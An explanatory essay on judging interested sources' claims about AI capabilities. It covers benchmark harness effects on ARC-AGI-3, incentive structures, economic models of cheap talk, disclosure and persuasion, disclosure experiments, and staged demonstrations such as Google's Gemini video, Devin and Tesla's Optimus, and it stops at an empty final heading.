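# Persuasion tactics in claims about AI capabilities and how evaluators should discount them

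## What does a claim about an AI system's capability assert?

A capability claim states that a given AI system can do a given kind of task, to a given standard, under given conditions. Developers make such claims whenever they launch a model. Their partners, investors and rivals also make them, as do critics and campaigners, often in the other direction. Nearly all of these people are interested sources, meaning that they gain or lose by what the listener believes. The listener may be an official drafting a rule, or a safety evaluator, someone who tests models for dangerous abilities. Neither can rerun every test, so both must decide how far to trust the source. The usual approach is to discount the claim, which means changing one's estimate by less than the claim invites, because the source might have said the same thing if it were false. Discounting a claim sensibly requires knowing what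 it states, and a single percentage can omit most of the information about the task, standard and conditions.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched the model GPT-6 Astra. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Its tasks are small turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the test, had run Astra itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its write-up of the results, gives two scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, and both are correct.

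The difference was the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. OpenAI had complained about the test's official harness that summer in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model still had a list of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the test's public games.

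ARC Prize now runs the test with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the two as answering "different evaluation questions", which seems right. The first measures how models compare on equal terms, while the second measures how well a model does when equipped roughly as its customers could equip it.

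### The parts of the claim

A model's name can cover several checkpoints, or saved versions, and the checkpoint tested may differ from the one on sale, as may the safeguards around it. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. The Astra launch post reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI ran that test without production safeguards, and the version it released that day refuses to write such attacks.

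Elicitation is the effort made to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, reasoning time or repeated attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning time did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI states in small print under its tables that every score is "the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum hardly matters for the adapter runs, where all six effort levels scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Some of that spread may be chance, because ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages. It would matter more under the standard harness, where scores start at 17.5%.

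Some harnesses deserve more suspicion than this one. The Decoder, a technology news site, described tests with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In that case, people had done much of the solving in advance. OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about puzzle games, and ARC Prize ran them on its unpublished "semi-private" games, so the objection is weak when applied to the 99.9%.

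A capability claim also needs to specify the task and the measure. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, both with the official harness, so a score is incomplete without the set of games. The percentage compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a human baseline, rather than counting games won. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed the level, which leaves out people who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. If that is about right, even Astra's lower score may beat a typical person, though the comparison is rough because the estimate may not cover the same games.

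A capability claim may also compare the model with others. OpenAI's table sets Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but the other two models were run on the standard harness. A footnote discloses Astra's settings but doesn't say that the other models ran without them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures for Astra and Sol as 62.7% and 7.8%, and concedes that TNW's own launch coverage reported 99.9% against 7.8% with no caveat. A forum user, intenex, quoted OpenAI as estimating that Sol would reach roughly 30% with Astra's settings, which would make 99.9% against 30% the other fair comparison. The table gives neither comparison, though Astra is far ahead of Sol in both.

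The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model, has OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads by 81.2% to 70.3% under the standard harness.

The regular place for this detail is the system card, a technical document that a developer publishes with a model to describe how it tested the model and what risks it found. Cards vary in how much detail they give. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to two Stanford researchers, Astra's card did not give the number of test items for one internal test. Forlini mainly covers several published figures that OpenAI changed around the launch, including Astra's score on that test.

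### What the listener is invited to infer

The last part of a capability claim is usually left unstated. OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening paragraphs of a post headed "A new generation of intelligence", and its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of Astra as AGI (artificial general intelligence). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A reader who sees a near-perfect score on a test with "AGI" in its name, next to a rival's 30.2%, will easily conclude that the system has reached human level in general.

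GPT-6 Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3 does not show a leap in everything. ARC Prize called the results a "step-function change" but in the same post declined to call the model AGI, because the games are closed-ended and deterministic and the real world is neither. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), where he described the system as impressive but saw no evidence yet on how robust the ability is. On the same page as the ARC-AGI-3 result, OpenAI's own tables show a much smaller gain on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which pools many tests into one number. Astra scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1.

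So a claim can mislead through what it leaves the listener to infer, even when every stated part is true. In 2024 the safety researcher Lawrence Chan reviewed several launch announcements in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* and concluded that specific statements about benchmark scores are almost always correct, while headline claims often mislead. One of his examples closely resembles the Astra table. OpenAI advertised a score of 88.7% for its model GPT-4o on a test of academic knowledge, beside rivals' scores. GPT-4o's score was obtained with a prompt that makes the model reason in steps, which the caption mentioned, and the rivals' scores were obtained without one. By the rivals' method, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

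Overclaiming is stating more capability than the evidence supports, and underclaiming is stating less. Neither word implies an intention to mislead. Someone could make either mistake with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores. It would be overclaiming to say that Astra masters unfamiliar games whatever software surrounds it, because it did not do so with the standard harness. It would be underclaiming to say that Astra "really" scores 63% and that the harness did the rest, because any developer can switch on the settings used for the higher score, and Sol got only 38.3% on the public games with the same settings. TNW's headline leans too far toward underclaiming by crediting the higher score to the harness and "not the model", although the article itself is careful.

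A listener should want calibration, which means that stated confidence matches results. When a calibrated person gives predictions a 70% chance, about 70% of them come true. On launch day, such a person could have been nearly certain that Astra beat Sol at these games, fairly confident that it would do better at other tasks that reward exploring and remembering, and much less sure about open-ended work.

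### Four meanings of "can"

Much confusion about capability comes from the word "can." "The model can do X" may mean that it has done X once, that it does X reliably, that it does X at an acceptable cost, or that doing X has an effect outside the test.

A claim about capability can depend heavily on repeated attempts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness called Schema to run the public games with one Claude model, reran every game that scored below 80 with a second Claude model, and kept the higher score. They state this rule openly, and the result fairly shows what these models can achieve with a second try, but not what a user should expect from the first. Astra's figures on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, separate first-attempt performance from performance with retries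 more clearly. The model solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The second number matters to someone who can check the answers and try again, but someone who has to act on the first answer faces a failure about one time in eight.

Without the cost of a run, readers can't tell from its score whether anyone would pay to have the task done that way. A higher score can cost more or less to achieve. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the 62.7% run. Running Astra with the standard harness and no reasoning cost $49,791 and produced a score of 35.2%. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

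A model's effects in the world depend on much besides the model. Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench but scores 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into attacks. The damage such a model could do also depends on who gets it without the safeguards and how quickly defenders patch, and neither test measures those factors.

Which meaning matters depends on the decision. A mathematician needs a proof only once. Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240, and the failed attempts along the way don't weaken the result. An attacker may also need only one success, so an evaluator of dangerous abilities has reason to care about the best of many tries, while a hospital buying software should care about the worst.

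### Why such claims persuade

In *Influence* (1984), the psychologist Robert Cialdini described several principles that lead people to say yes. Three of them account for much of the persuasion in AI announcements. People defer to those who appear to be experts (authority), judge what is right by what others are doing (social proof), and value a thing more when it is hard to get (scarcity).

Capability claims reach the public in several common forms. A demonstration works because people trust what they have watched, and they do not see the runs that nobody filmed. People trust a score because it looks like a measurement, especially when it has a decimal point. A leak is persuasive because exclusive information seems more valuable. In an experiment that Cialdini recounts, beef buyers ordered about twice as much when they heard that supplies would shrink, and about six times as much when they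 also heard that the news was exclusive. An endorsement persuades through authority when it comes from an expert, and through social proof when it comes from several customers. A restricted release persuades through scarcity, since people tend to assume that anything a company holds back must be powerful.

OpenAI used most of these tactics at once when it launched Astra. It showed edited clips of the model at work, quoted satisfied users at several companies, and first released the model to "a limited set of organizations". It also quoted Greg Kamradt, who leads the ARC Prize Foundation, describing Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Marcus complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received an advance look.

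These tactics don't make a claim false. Kamradt's endorsement persuades by authority, but Kamradt also runs the test, and the foundation published both scores, the costs and replays of the games for doubters to inspect. Cialdini himself says people rely on these cues because they are usually good guides, since experts do tend to know more and popular products are often popular because they are good. An evaluator who discounted the 99.9% because it came with a slogan and admiring quotations would have been wrong about the score.

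## What can be learned from a source that gains by being believed?

A source with a stake in the answer can still be right, as OpenAI was about GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from such a source since the 1970s. In their models, this depends on how much the source's interests differ from the listener's, whether the source can prove what it says, who designed the test, and how hard or damaging it would be for the source to make a false claim. An outsider can often find out, at least roughly, where an AI company stands on each of these.

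### Who gains from what

| Who speaks | Reasons to claim more | Reasons to claim less |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, to customers and investors | Sales, share price, recruitment | Liability for promises the product can't keep |
| The same developers, to regulators | Alarm may bring rules that small competitors can't afford | A model below a danger threshold escapes extra duties |
| Rivals, about each other | A formidable competitor is an argument for more money or government help | Customers stay if the other model looks ordinary |
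| Security vendors | Fear of AI attacks sells defences | Nobody buys a defence against an unstoppable attacker |
| Academics | Journals and funders like striking successes | They like striking failures too |
| Critics with a public position | Some have built a reputation on warning of danger | Others have built one on predicting that AI would stall |
| Safety groups | Donors and lawmakers respond to danger | False alarms cost credibility, and many groups need developers' goodwill to get access to models |

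In every row of the table, the incentives run in more than one direction, and in the first two rows the audience matters more than the speaker. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, accuses AI chiefs such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman of presenting AI as a messiah to investors and as Lucifer to Congress. Both descriptions assume very powerful AI, so an executive who gives both is claiming the same level of capability to each audience. cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) relays the related charge that big laboratories call for a slowdown because strict rules would shut out smaller competitors and open-source projects. If that is right, those laboratories gain by overclaiming to governments as well. The incentive shifts toward understating capability only when a law or the company's own policy attaches duties to a certain level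 of capability, because finding that a system has not reached that level saves the company time and money.

Security vendors have a simpler incentive. In 2025 a working paper from MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, attributed about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks to AI. Safe Security stood to gain from that claim, even though the paper also carried MIT's name. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, called the figure absurd, and MIT took the paper down.

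Analysts who sell their opinions have an interest in sounding sure. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm with paying clients, wrote in *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of reaching the state of the art again "have dropped to zero". The firm had real evidence, including departures from DeepMind's reinforcement learning teams, but that evidence justified only lower odds, not zero. It had also told its clients much the same thing months earlier, so it had a position to defend. On September 30, Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google's new model was level with GPT-6 Astra on its index and 23 points above Google's last model outside the lighter Flash range. According to Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic edition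 of a Financial Times interview, Google's researchers had pinned the SemiAnalysis verdict up at their desks, and they asked for a retraction after Gemini returned to the top of the rankings in November.

Evaluators can discount a claim less, or not at all, when it goes against the source's interest. Praise for Astra from a critic like Gary Marcus is therefore stronger evidence than the same praise from one of OpenAI's launch partners.

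### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind addressed three audiences in about two months in the autumn of 2026. On September 30, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of DeepMind in August, announced "our next era of frontier intelligence" to customers in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose likely readers are regulators and safety researchers, followed in October and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." In the November 29 interview, whose readers included investors, Kavukcuoglu credited the laboratory's recent leap in capability and its faster releases to self-improvement. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, "a major factor".

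Each statement had a clear incentive behind it. In a safety report, a finding that AI was speeding up AI research would have invited alarm and perhaps extra precautions. The interview came a month after Alphabet, Google's parent, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day, when investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. Claiming that the laboratory's models improve themselves would help justify that spending to investors.

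Yet the two statements can both be true, because the October finding is about the pace of the whole process, from idea to finished model, while the November remark is about what contributed to the gains. AI can contribute a lot without changing the overall pace if progress would otherwise have slowed, as it may when the easy improvements run out. It can also greatly speed up one part of the work and leave the rest unchanged. Huxiu cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole process. If writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to build a new model, and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the whole job still takes 82% as long as before.

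DeepMind's own figures fit this reading. The News International reports that the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, while around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. According to Huxiu, AI finished the remaining 11.9% with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Huxiu also describes the 91% as the share of changes that AI "completed", which is a stronger claim. By these figures, AI writes most of the code at DeepMind, but people still direct much of the work. A speaker could truthfully quote the 91% to impress an audience or the 88% to reassure it.

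Timing doesn't explain the difference. DeepMind launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, so something might have changed after the report's data ended. But Kavukcuoglu told Morris there had been no great sudden change, and bets made six or seven months earlier had gradually produced results. That puts the bets in April or May, well inside the period the report covers.

The two accounts are in some tension over causes. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that Google credited Argon's above-trend score on its internal index to more computing power and organisational investment. In November, Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for gains that presumably include Argon's. Both may have played a part, but each audience heard about the cause that suited it. Neither Morris nor The News International quotes a full sentence from Kavukcuoglu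 on self-improvement, so "a major factor" may be a journalist's summary of something more careful.

An evaluator should put more weight on the October finding, even though it also had an incentive behind it, because it gives a specific quantity that next year's report can contradict. It is reasonable to estimate from the two that by September AI was saving DeepMind's engineers a great deal of work but had not yet changed overall progress by an amount the laboratory could detect. The interview is weak evidence that this had changed by late November.

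### When talk is cheap

Economists would call the November remark cheap talk, because it took no money or effort to make and nobody outside the company could check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much such talk can convey. In its main example, a source knows a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which here stands for how good a model is at some task. A listener hears the source's message and tries to estimate the number accurately. The source wants the estimate to exceed the true number by a fixed amount, called the bias, and the listener knows its size.

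If the listener subtracts 0.1 to correct for a bias of 0.1, a source that expects this will add another 0.1. The listener will then allow for that too, and the exact numbers soon become uninformative. The source can credibly say only "low", for anything below 0.3, or "high", for anything above it. The listener should guess the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A source whose true number is exactly 0.3 would like the listener to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so it does equally well with either word. A source whose number is below 0.3 does better by honestly saying "low", and one whose number is above 0.3 does better by honestly saying "high".

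A third word would not fit. Each category must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or the source will be tempted to lie near the boundaries. With a bias of 0.1, that difference is 0.4, so two categories fit, with widths of 0.3 and 0.7. Three would not fit even if the lowest had zero width, because the other two would need 0.4 and 0.8, which is more than the whole scale. Three words do fit if the bias is only 0.05. Once the bias reaches 0.25, "high" must be 1.0 wider than "low", which leaves no room for "low", so the source says "high" whatever the truth and the listener learns nothing.

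The low category is narrower, so a boastful source's admission locates the truth more precisely than its boast does. Even coarse talk is useful. At a bias of 0.1, hearing one of the two words cuts the listener's expected squared error by 63%. The exact figures don't carry over to AI companies, because nobody has measured their bias and it may change sign between a shareholders' meeting and a parliamentary hearing. The general result still applies, so a moderately biased source can reliably convey "much better than the last one", but not "23% better" unless somebody can check the 23%.

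Consulting more sources helps only if they are biased in different directions. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyzes a listener who consults two fully informed experts in turn. The listener never gained from the second expert when both were biased in the same direction, but always did when their biases were opposed. A policymaker who has heard one optimistic developer therefore learns more from a competent critic than from another developer with the same message.

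### When claims can be proved

Some claims come with proof, such as logs that anyone can inspect. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sources that can withhold information but cannot lie. In their models, the audience assumes that a silent source is hiding bad news, so the source discloses what it knows. Economists call this result unravelling.

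If quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the listener assumes that a silent source is average, at 0.5, then every source above 0.5 has a reason to show its result. The sources that remain silent now average 0.25, and once the listener works this out, every source above 0.25 has a reason to speak as well. The process repeats until only the worst source has nothing to gain by speaking. The listener's suspicion of silence is therefore enough to give every other source a reason to disclose its result, even when no one requires it.

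Unravelling breaks down if the source may have nothing to show, as Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In the same example, suppose 90% of sources have tested their product and 10% have not, and that nobody can prove the absence of a test. The unravelling stops at 0.24. A source with a worse result keeps quiet and passes for one that never ran the test, and 0.24 is also the listener's correct estimate for any silent source. About two thirds of the silent sources are hiding a result, but the listener can't tell which. If only half of all sources have run the test, the cut-off rises to 0.41, so the listener should rate a silent source not much below average.

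A missing number should count more heavily against a claim when the source is unlikely to lack it. Kavukcuoglu told Morris that Neon, one of the new Gemini models, had set daily records for use and that early indicators were very strong, but declined to give user numbers or market share. Google certainly has the user numbers. Similarly, OpenAI must know how many items were in the internal test on Astra's system card, though the card doesn't say. Such omissions should lower a listener's estimate, but by less if the company has another reason to withhold the number, such as keeping a good figure from competitors. A missing result on a test that few developers run should lower the estimate much less, because the company may not have run it.

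### When the seller designs the test

A source that chooses what to test can mislead a listener on average, even if it publishes every result honestly. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how large this effect can be. Their example uses a prosecutor and a judge, but the arithmetic is the same for a seller and a buyer.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 products are good, and that a buyer accepts a product only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. With no test, the buyer rejects everything. With a perfect test, the buyer accepts the 30 good products. The seller does better with a lenient test that passes all 30 good products and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Even a buyer who knows exactly how the test works and reasons without error will accept all 60 products that pass, because each has an even chance of being good.

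The buyer gains nothing from the test. The buyer would have been right about 70 products in 100 by rejecting them all. With the test, the buyer is right about the 30 good products that passed and the 40 bad ones that failed, which is also 70. The seller gets all the benefit without making a false statement or hiding a result.

The buyer's best defence is to demand more certainty. If the buyer can credibly refuse any product that is less than 75% certain to be good, the seller can get only 10 bad products through with the 30 good ones, and the buyer judges 90 of the 100 products correctly. If the buyer demands 90% certainty, only about 3 bad products get through. This is one reason for a regulator to announce a demanding standard before it sees any test results, since afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever it is offered.

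Kamenica and Gentzkow's model generously assumes that the seller commits to the test in advance and publishes the outcome whatever it is. A developer that can run many benchmarks and pick which to report has more freedom than that seller.

### When a claim costs something

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes how an honest source can be believed when it cannot prove its claim directly. In the model, employers can't see how able an applicant is. Able workers produce 2 units and the others produce 1, and schooling doesn't change what anyone produces. But each unit of schooling takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in wages for an able worker and 1 for anyone else. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, an able worker who studies nets 2 minus 0.75, or 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without studying. A less able worker who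 studies would net 2 minus 1.5, or 0.5, and does better without the schooling. Only able workers therefore choose to study, so employers are right to treat the schooling as a sign of ability.

The requirement has to lie between 1 and 2 units. If employers ask for less than 1, everybody gets the diploma, and if they ask for more than 2, nobody does. A cost by itself therefore proves nothing. An act is a costly signal only when it would cost the source more if its claim were false, which people often forget when a company does something expensive. An advertising campaign costs the same whether or not the product works, although a company with a poor product may find it harder to earn the money back. Withholding a model from sale is likewise a costly signal only if it would cost a company with a weaker model more.

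Letting an outsider run the test comes closer to Spence's condition, because it is easy for a developer whose model will perform well and embarrassing for one whose model won't. OpenAI took that risk when ARC Prize ran Astra on unpublished games under ARC Prize's own rules. According to cnBeta, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it was willing to go further and admit an outside evaluation team, with nearly the access of its own employees, to supervise training and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic risked little by announcing this, so the offer becomes a signal only once the team is inside and free to publish what it finds.

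### How people read silence

These models assume that listeners reason well, but real listeners fall short in fairly consistent ways. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran the disclosure game in a laboratory for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. A receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should reveal it, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

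Senders with high numbers did reveal them, but many with low numbers kept quiet and benefited, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. The senders' stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average. Receivers became properly suspicious only when they got feedback round after round. In an earlier experiment by Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey, *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-bid Auctions* (1989), sellers could reveal or conceal the quality of what they were auctioning, and with repetition the market did move towards the predicted unravelling. The two results are consistent if people need practice with quick feedback to learn to distrust silence. People who read AI announcements seldom get such feedback, since the truth about a claim may take months to come out, if it ever does.

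Film releases offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because it is bad. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30% more box-office revenue in the United States, after controlling for quality. Audiences then rated these films lower than they had expected. Studios chose which films to withhold, so some other difference between the two groups may explain part of the effect.

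Forcing a source to disclose doesn't fully solve the problem, because the source can make the answer hard to find or understand. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin made senders report their number but let them either state it plainly or give it as a string of up to twenty numbers for the receiver to add up under a time limit. Senders made their reports complex more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers misjudged the complex ones. The Gemini 4 Argon safety report runs to 217 pages. Much of that length is surely there because the subject needs it, and the finding on AI research has its own clear heading, but few people will check a claim deep inside such a long document.

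Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang, in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), found that senders told more of the truth than their interests dictated, and that receivers relied on them more than the cheap-talk model predicts. But the senders were student volunteers, and a corporate press office may not be as honest.

### What happens when the source admits its interest

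A common remedy is to make sources declare their conflicts of interest so that listeners can allow for them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with 147 undergraduates in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Estimators guessed the value of jars of coins after seeing each jar briefly from a few feet away. Before each guess, an adviser, who could examine the jar closely, sent the estimator a suggested figure. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in one of these the estimator knew about this incentive.

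| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high estimates, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Their average advice rose by $4.00, perhaps because they expected the estimators to discount it and perhaps because they felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. Estimators who knew of the conflict of interest discounted the advice by only about $2.70 more, so their estimates ended up higher than those of estimators who had not been warned.

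Later studies have not settled how general this is. The same three researchers found similar harm in further experiments (*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, 2011). Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found neither harm nor benefit in a different advice game (*Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*, 2013). Disclosure looks better when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn the conflict down, and many more did so when they would have had to disclose it. On balance, disclosure is worth having, but listeners shouldn't count on it to make them discount the advice by the right amount.

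Listeners sometimes discount too much. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors summaries of trials of made-up drugs, varying the quality of the trial and the funding statement. The 269 doctors who responded took quality into account, but their odds of prescribing a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health, a government agency, had funded it. This penalty was about the same for rigorous trials as for sloppy ones. A sponsor has much less room to skew the result of a large, well-run trial than of a small, loose one, so a flat penalty is too harsh on rigorous trials and may be too lenient on sloppy ones. Evaluators who discount every developer's claim by the same amount make the same mistake, and give developers no reason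 to pay for better tests.

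## What does a demonstration prove?

How much to discount a demonstration depends on how much of the work the audience could see. If a system does a task in front of witnesses with no hidden help, it can do that task at least once, whatever the presenter stands to gain. But one success is very little evidence that the system can do it reliably.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose a system succeeds on 10% of its tries. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. A company that films 20 tries will have at least one success to show about 88% of the time, and a film of that success alone will look like a film of a system that never fails. This calculation assumes the tries are independent, like rolls of a die. In practice, a system may fail the same task every time for the same reason, and then retries help less.

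A single try, announced in advance, is better evidence, though still weak. A system that works 5% of the time would pass it one time in twenty, so with 95% confidence, one success rules out only success rates below 5%. Twenty successes in a row rule out rates below 86%. To be 95% confident that a system works at least 95% of the time, an evaluator needs 59 successes in a row, or 93 tries if one of them fails, which is more than a launch event has time for.

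Retries are fair when the user can check each answer, as with Astra's four attempts on SRE-Bench, but they mislead an audience that sees one attempt and doesn't know about nineteen others.

A presenter can leave out more than retries. Editing can remove pauses and mistakes. A person may have supplied hints, repaired the work or operated the machine. The builders may have chosen a task they had already practised, or shown the best of many variants of the model. The presenter may also omit the cost, including the cost of failed attempts.

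### Three staged demonstrations

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new model, Gemini, appeared to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google had given the model still frames and typed prompts, and that it had not responded to voice or video. When the presenter squeezed a rubber duck, for example, the prompt included the fact that the duck squeaked.

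Google had published much of this itself on the day of the film. In *How it's Made*, Chen (2023) set out prompts behind several scenes. For the trick with a ball under one of three cups, Chen told the model where the ball started, showed it two swaps with the answers, and then asked about a third. Chen admitted that the model sometimes got this wrong. In the film, Gemini seems to invent a geography game, but Chen's prompt explained the game and gave examples of a right and a wrong guess. Fortune (2023) quoted Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, as saying that the video was "completely real" and so were all the prompts and responses. That is hard to reconcile with the geography prompt, unless Google used another prompt that Chen left out. The model could reason about a series of pictures, but most viewers will have come away believing that it could hold a live conversation about video.

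Cognition, a start-up, had a similar success in March 2024 with Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) said that Devin could do real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and showed it doing one in a video. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reported that Carl Brown, a veteran developer, went through the video and concluded that Devin had not completed the advertised task.

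Devin went on general sale that December, and outsiders could then choose the tasks. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe 20 tasks that their laboratory, Answer.AI, gave it. Three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. The first two tasks both succeeded, which would happen about one time in 63 if the three successes had fallen at random among the 20. Perhaps the team began with easier tasks, as people tend to do with a new tool. Had they stopped after those two, they would have reported only successes. In *Testing Devin* (2024), tuliren, an engineer at another AI company, reports spending $212 on ten tasks, of which Devin fully completed only the simplest.

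Wu's post also included a benchmark result that was a much better guide to Devin's performance than the film. Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a sample of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, against 1.96% for the best earlier system. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but anyone who expected Devin to succeed about one time in seven would not have been surprised by the results of either trial.

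Some of Devin's critics also overclaimed. The 85% failure rate in TweakTown's headline counts the three inconclusive tasks as failures, and one of those required something the hosting service doesn't allow. In *Blame Devin*, Tangermann called Devin "astonishingly bad at its job" based on the same 20 tasks. Even if those tasks were a fair sample of the team's work, three successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 38%.

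Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at an event near Los Angeles in October 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) cited people familiar with the matter who said the robots walked by themselves but employees elsewhere oversaw many of the interactions. Elon Musk didn't mention this in his webcast remarks, though a video appears to show a robot bartender telling a guest that a human was assisting it. Gene Munster, an investor who attended, said he had been "fooled".

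The event showed that the robot's body could pour a drink, but almost nothing about whether software could direct that body. Doubts about Optimus have continued since then. In December 2025, a robot handing out water in Miami raised both hands to its head and fell over backward. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reports that some viewers thought the robot was copying a remote operator taking off a headset. Musk has said that nobody was controlling the robot in other performances, including a kung fu routine, and that may well be true. But because Tesla did not disclose the operators at one demonstration, its word is no longer enough to establish that a robot is acting on its own.

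### Two programs that agents built

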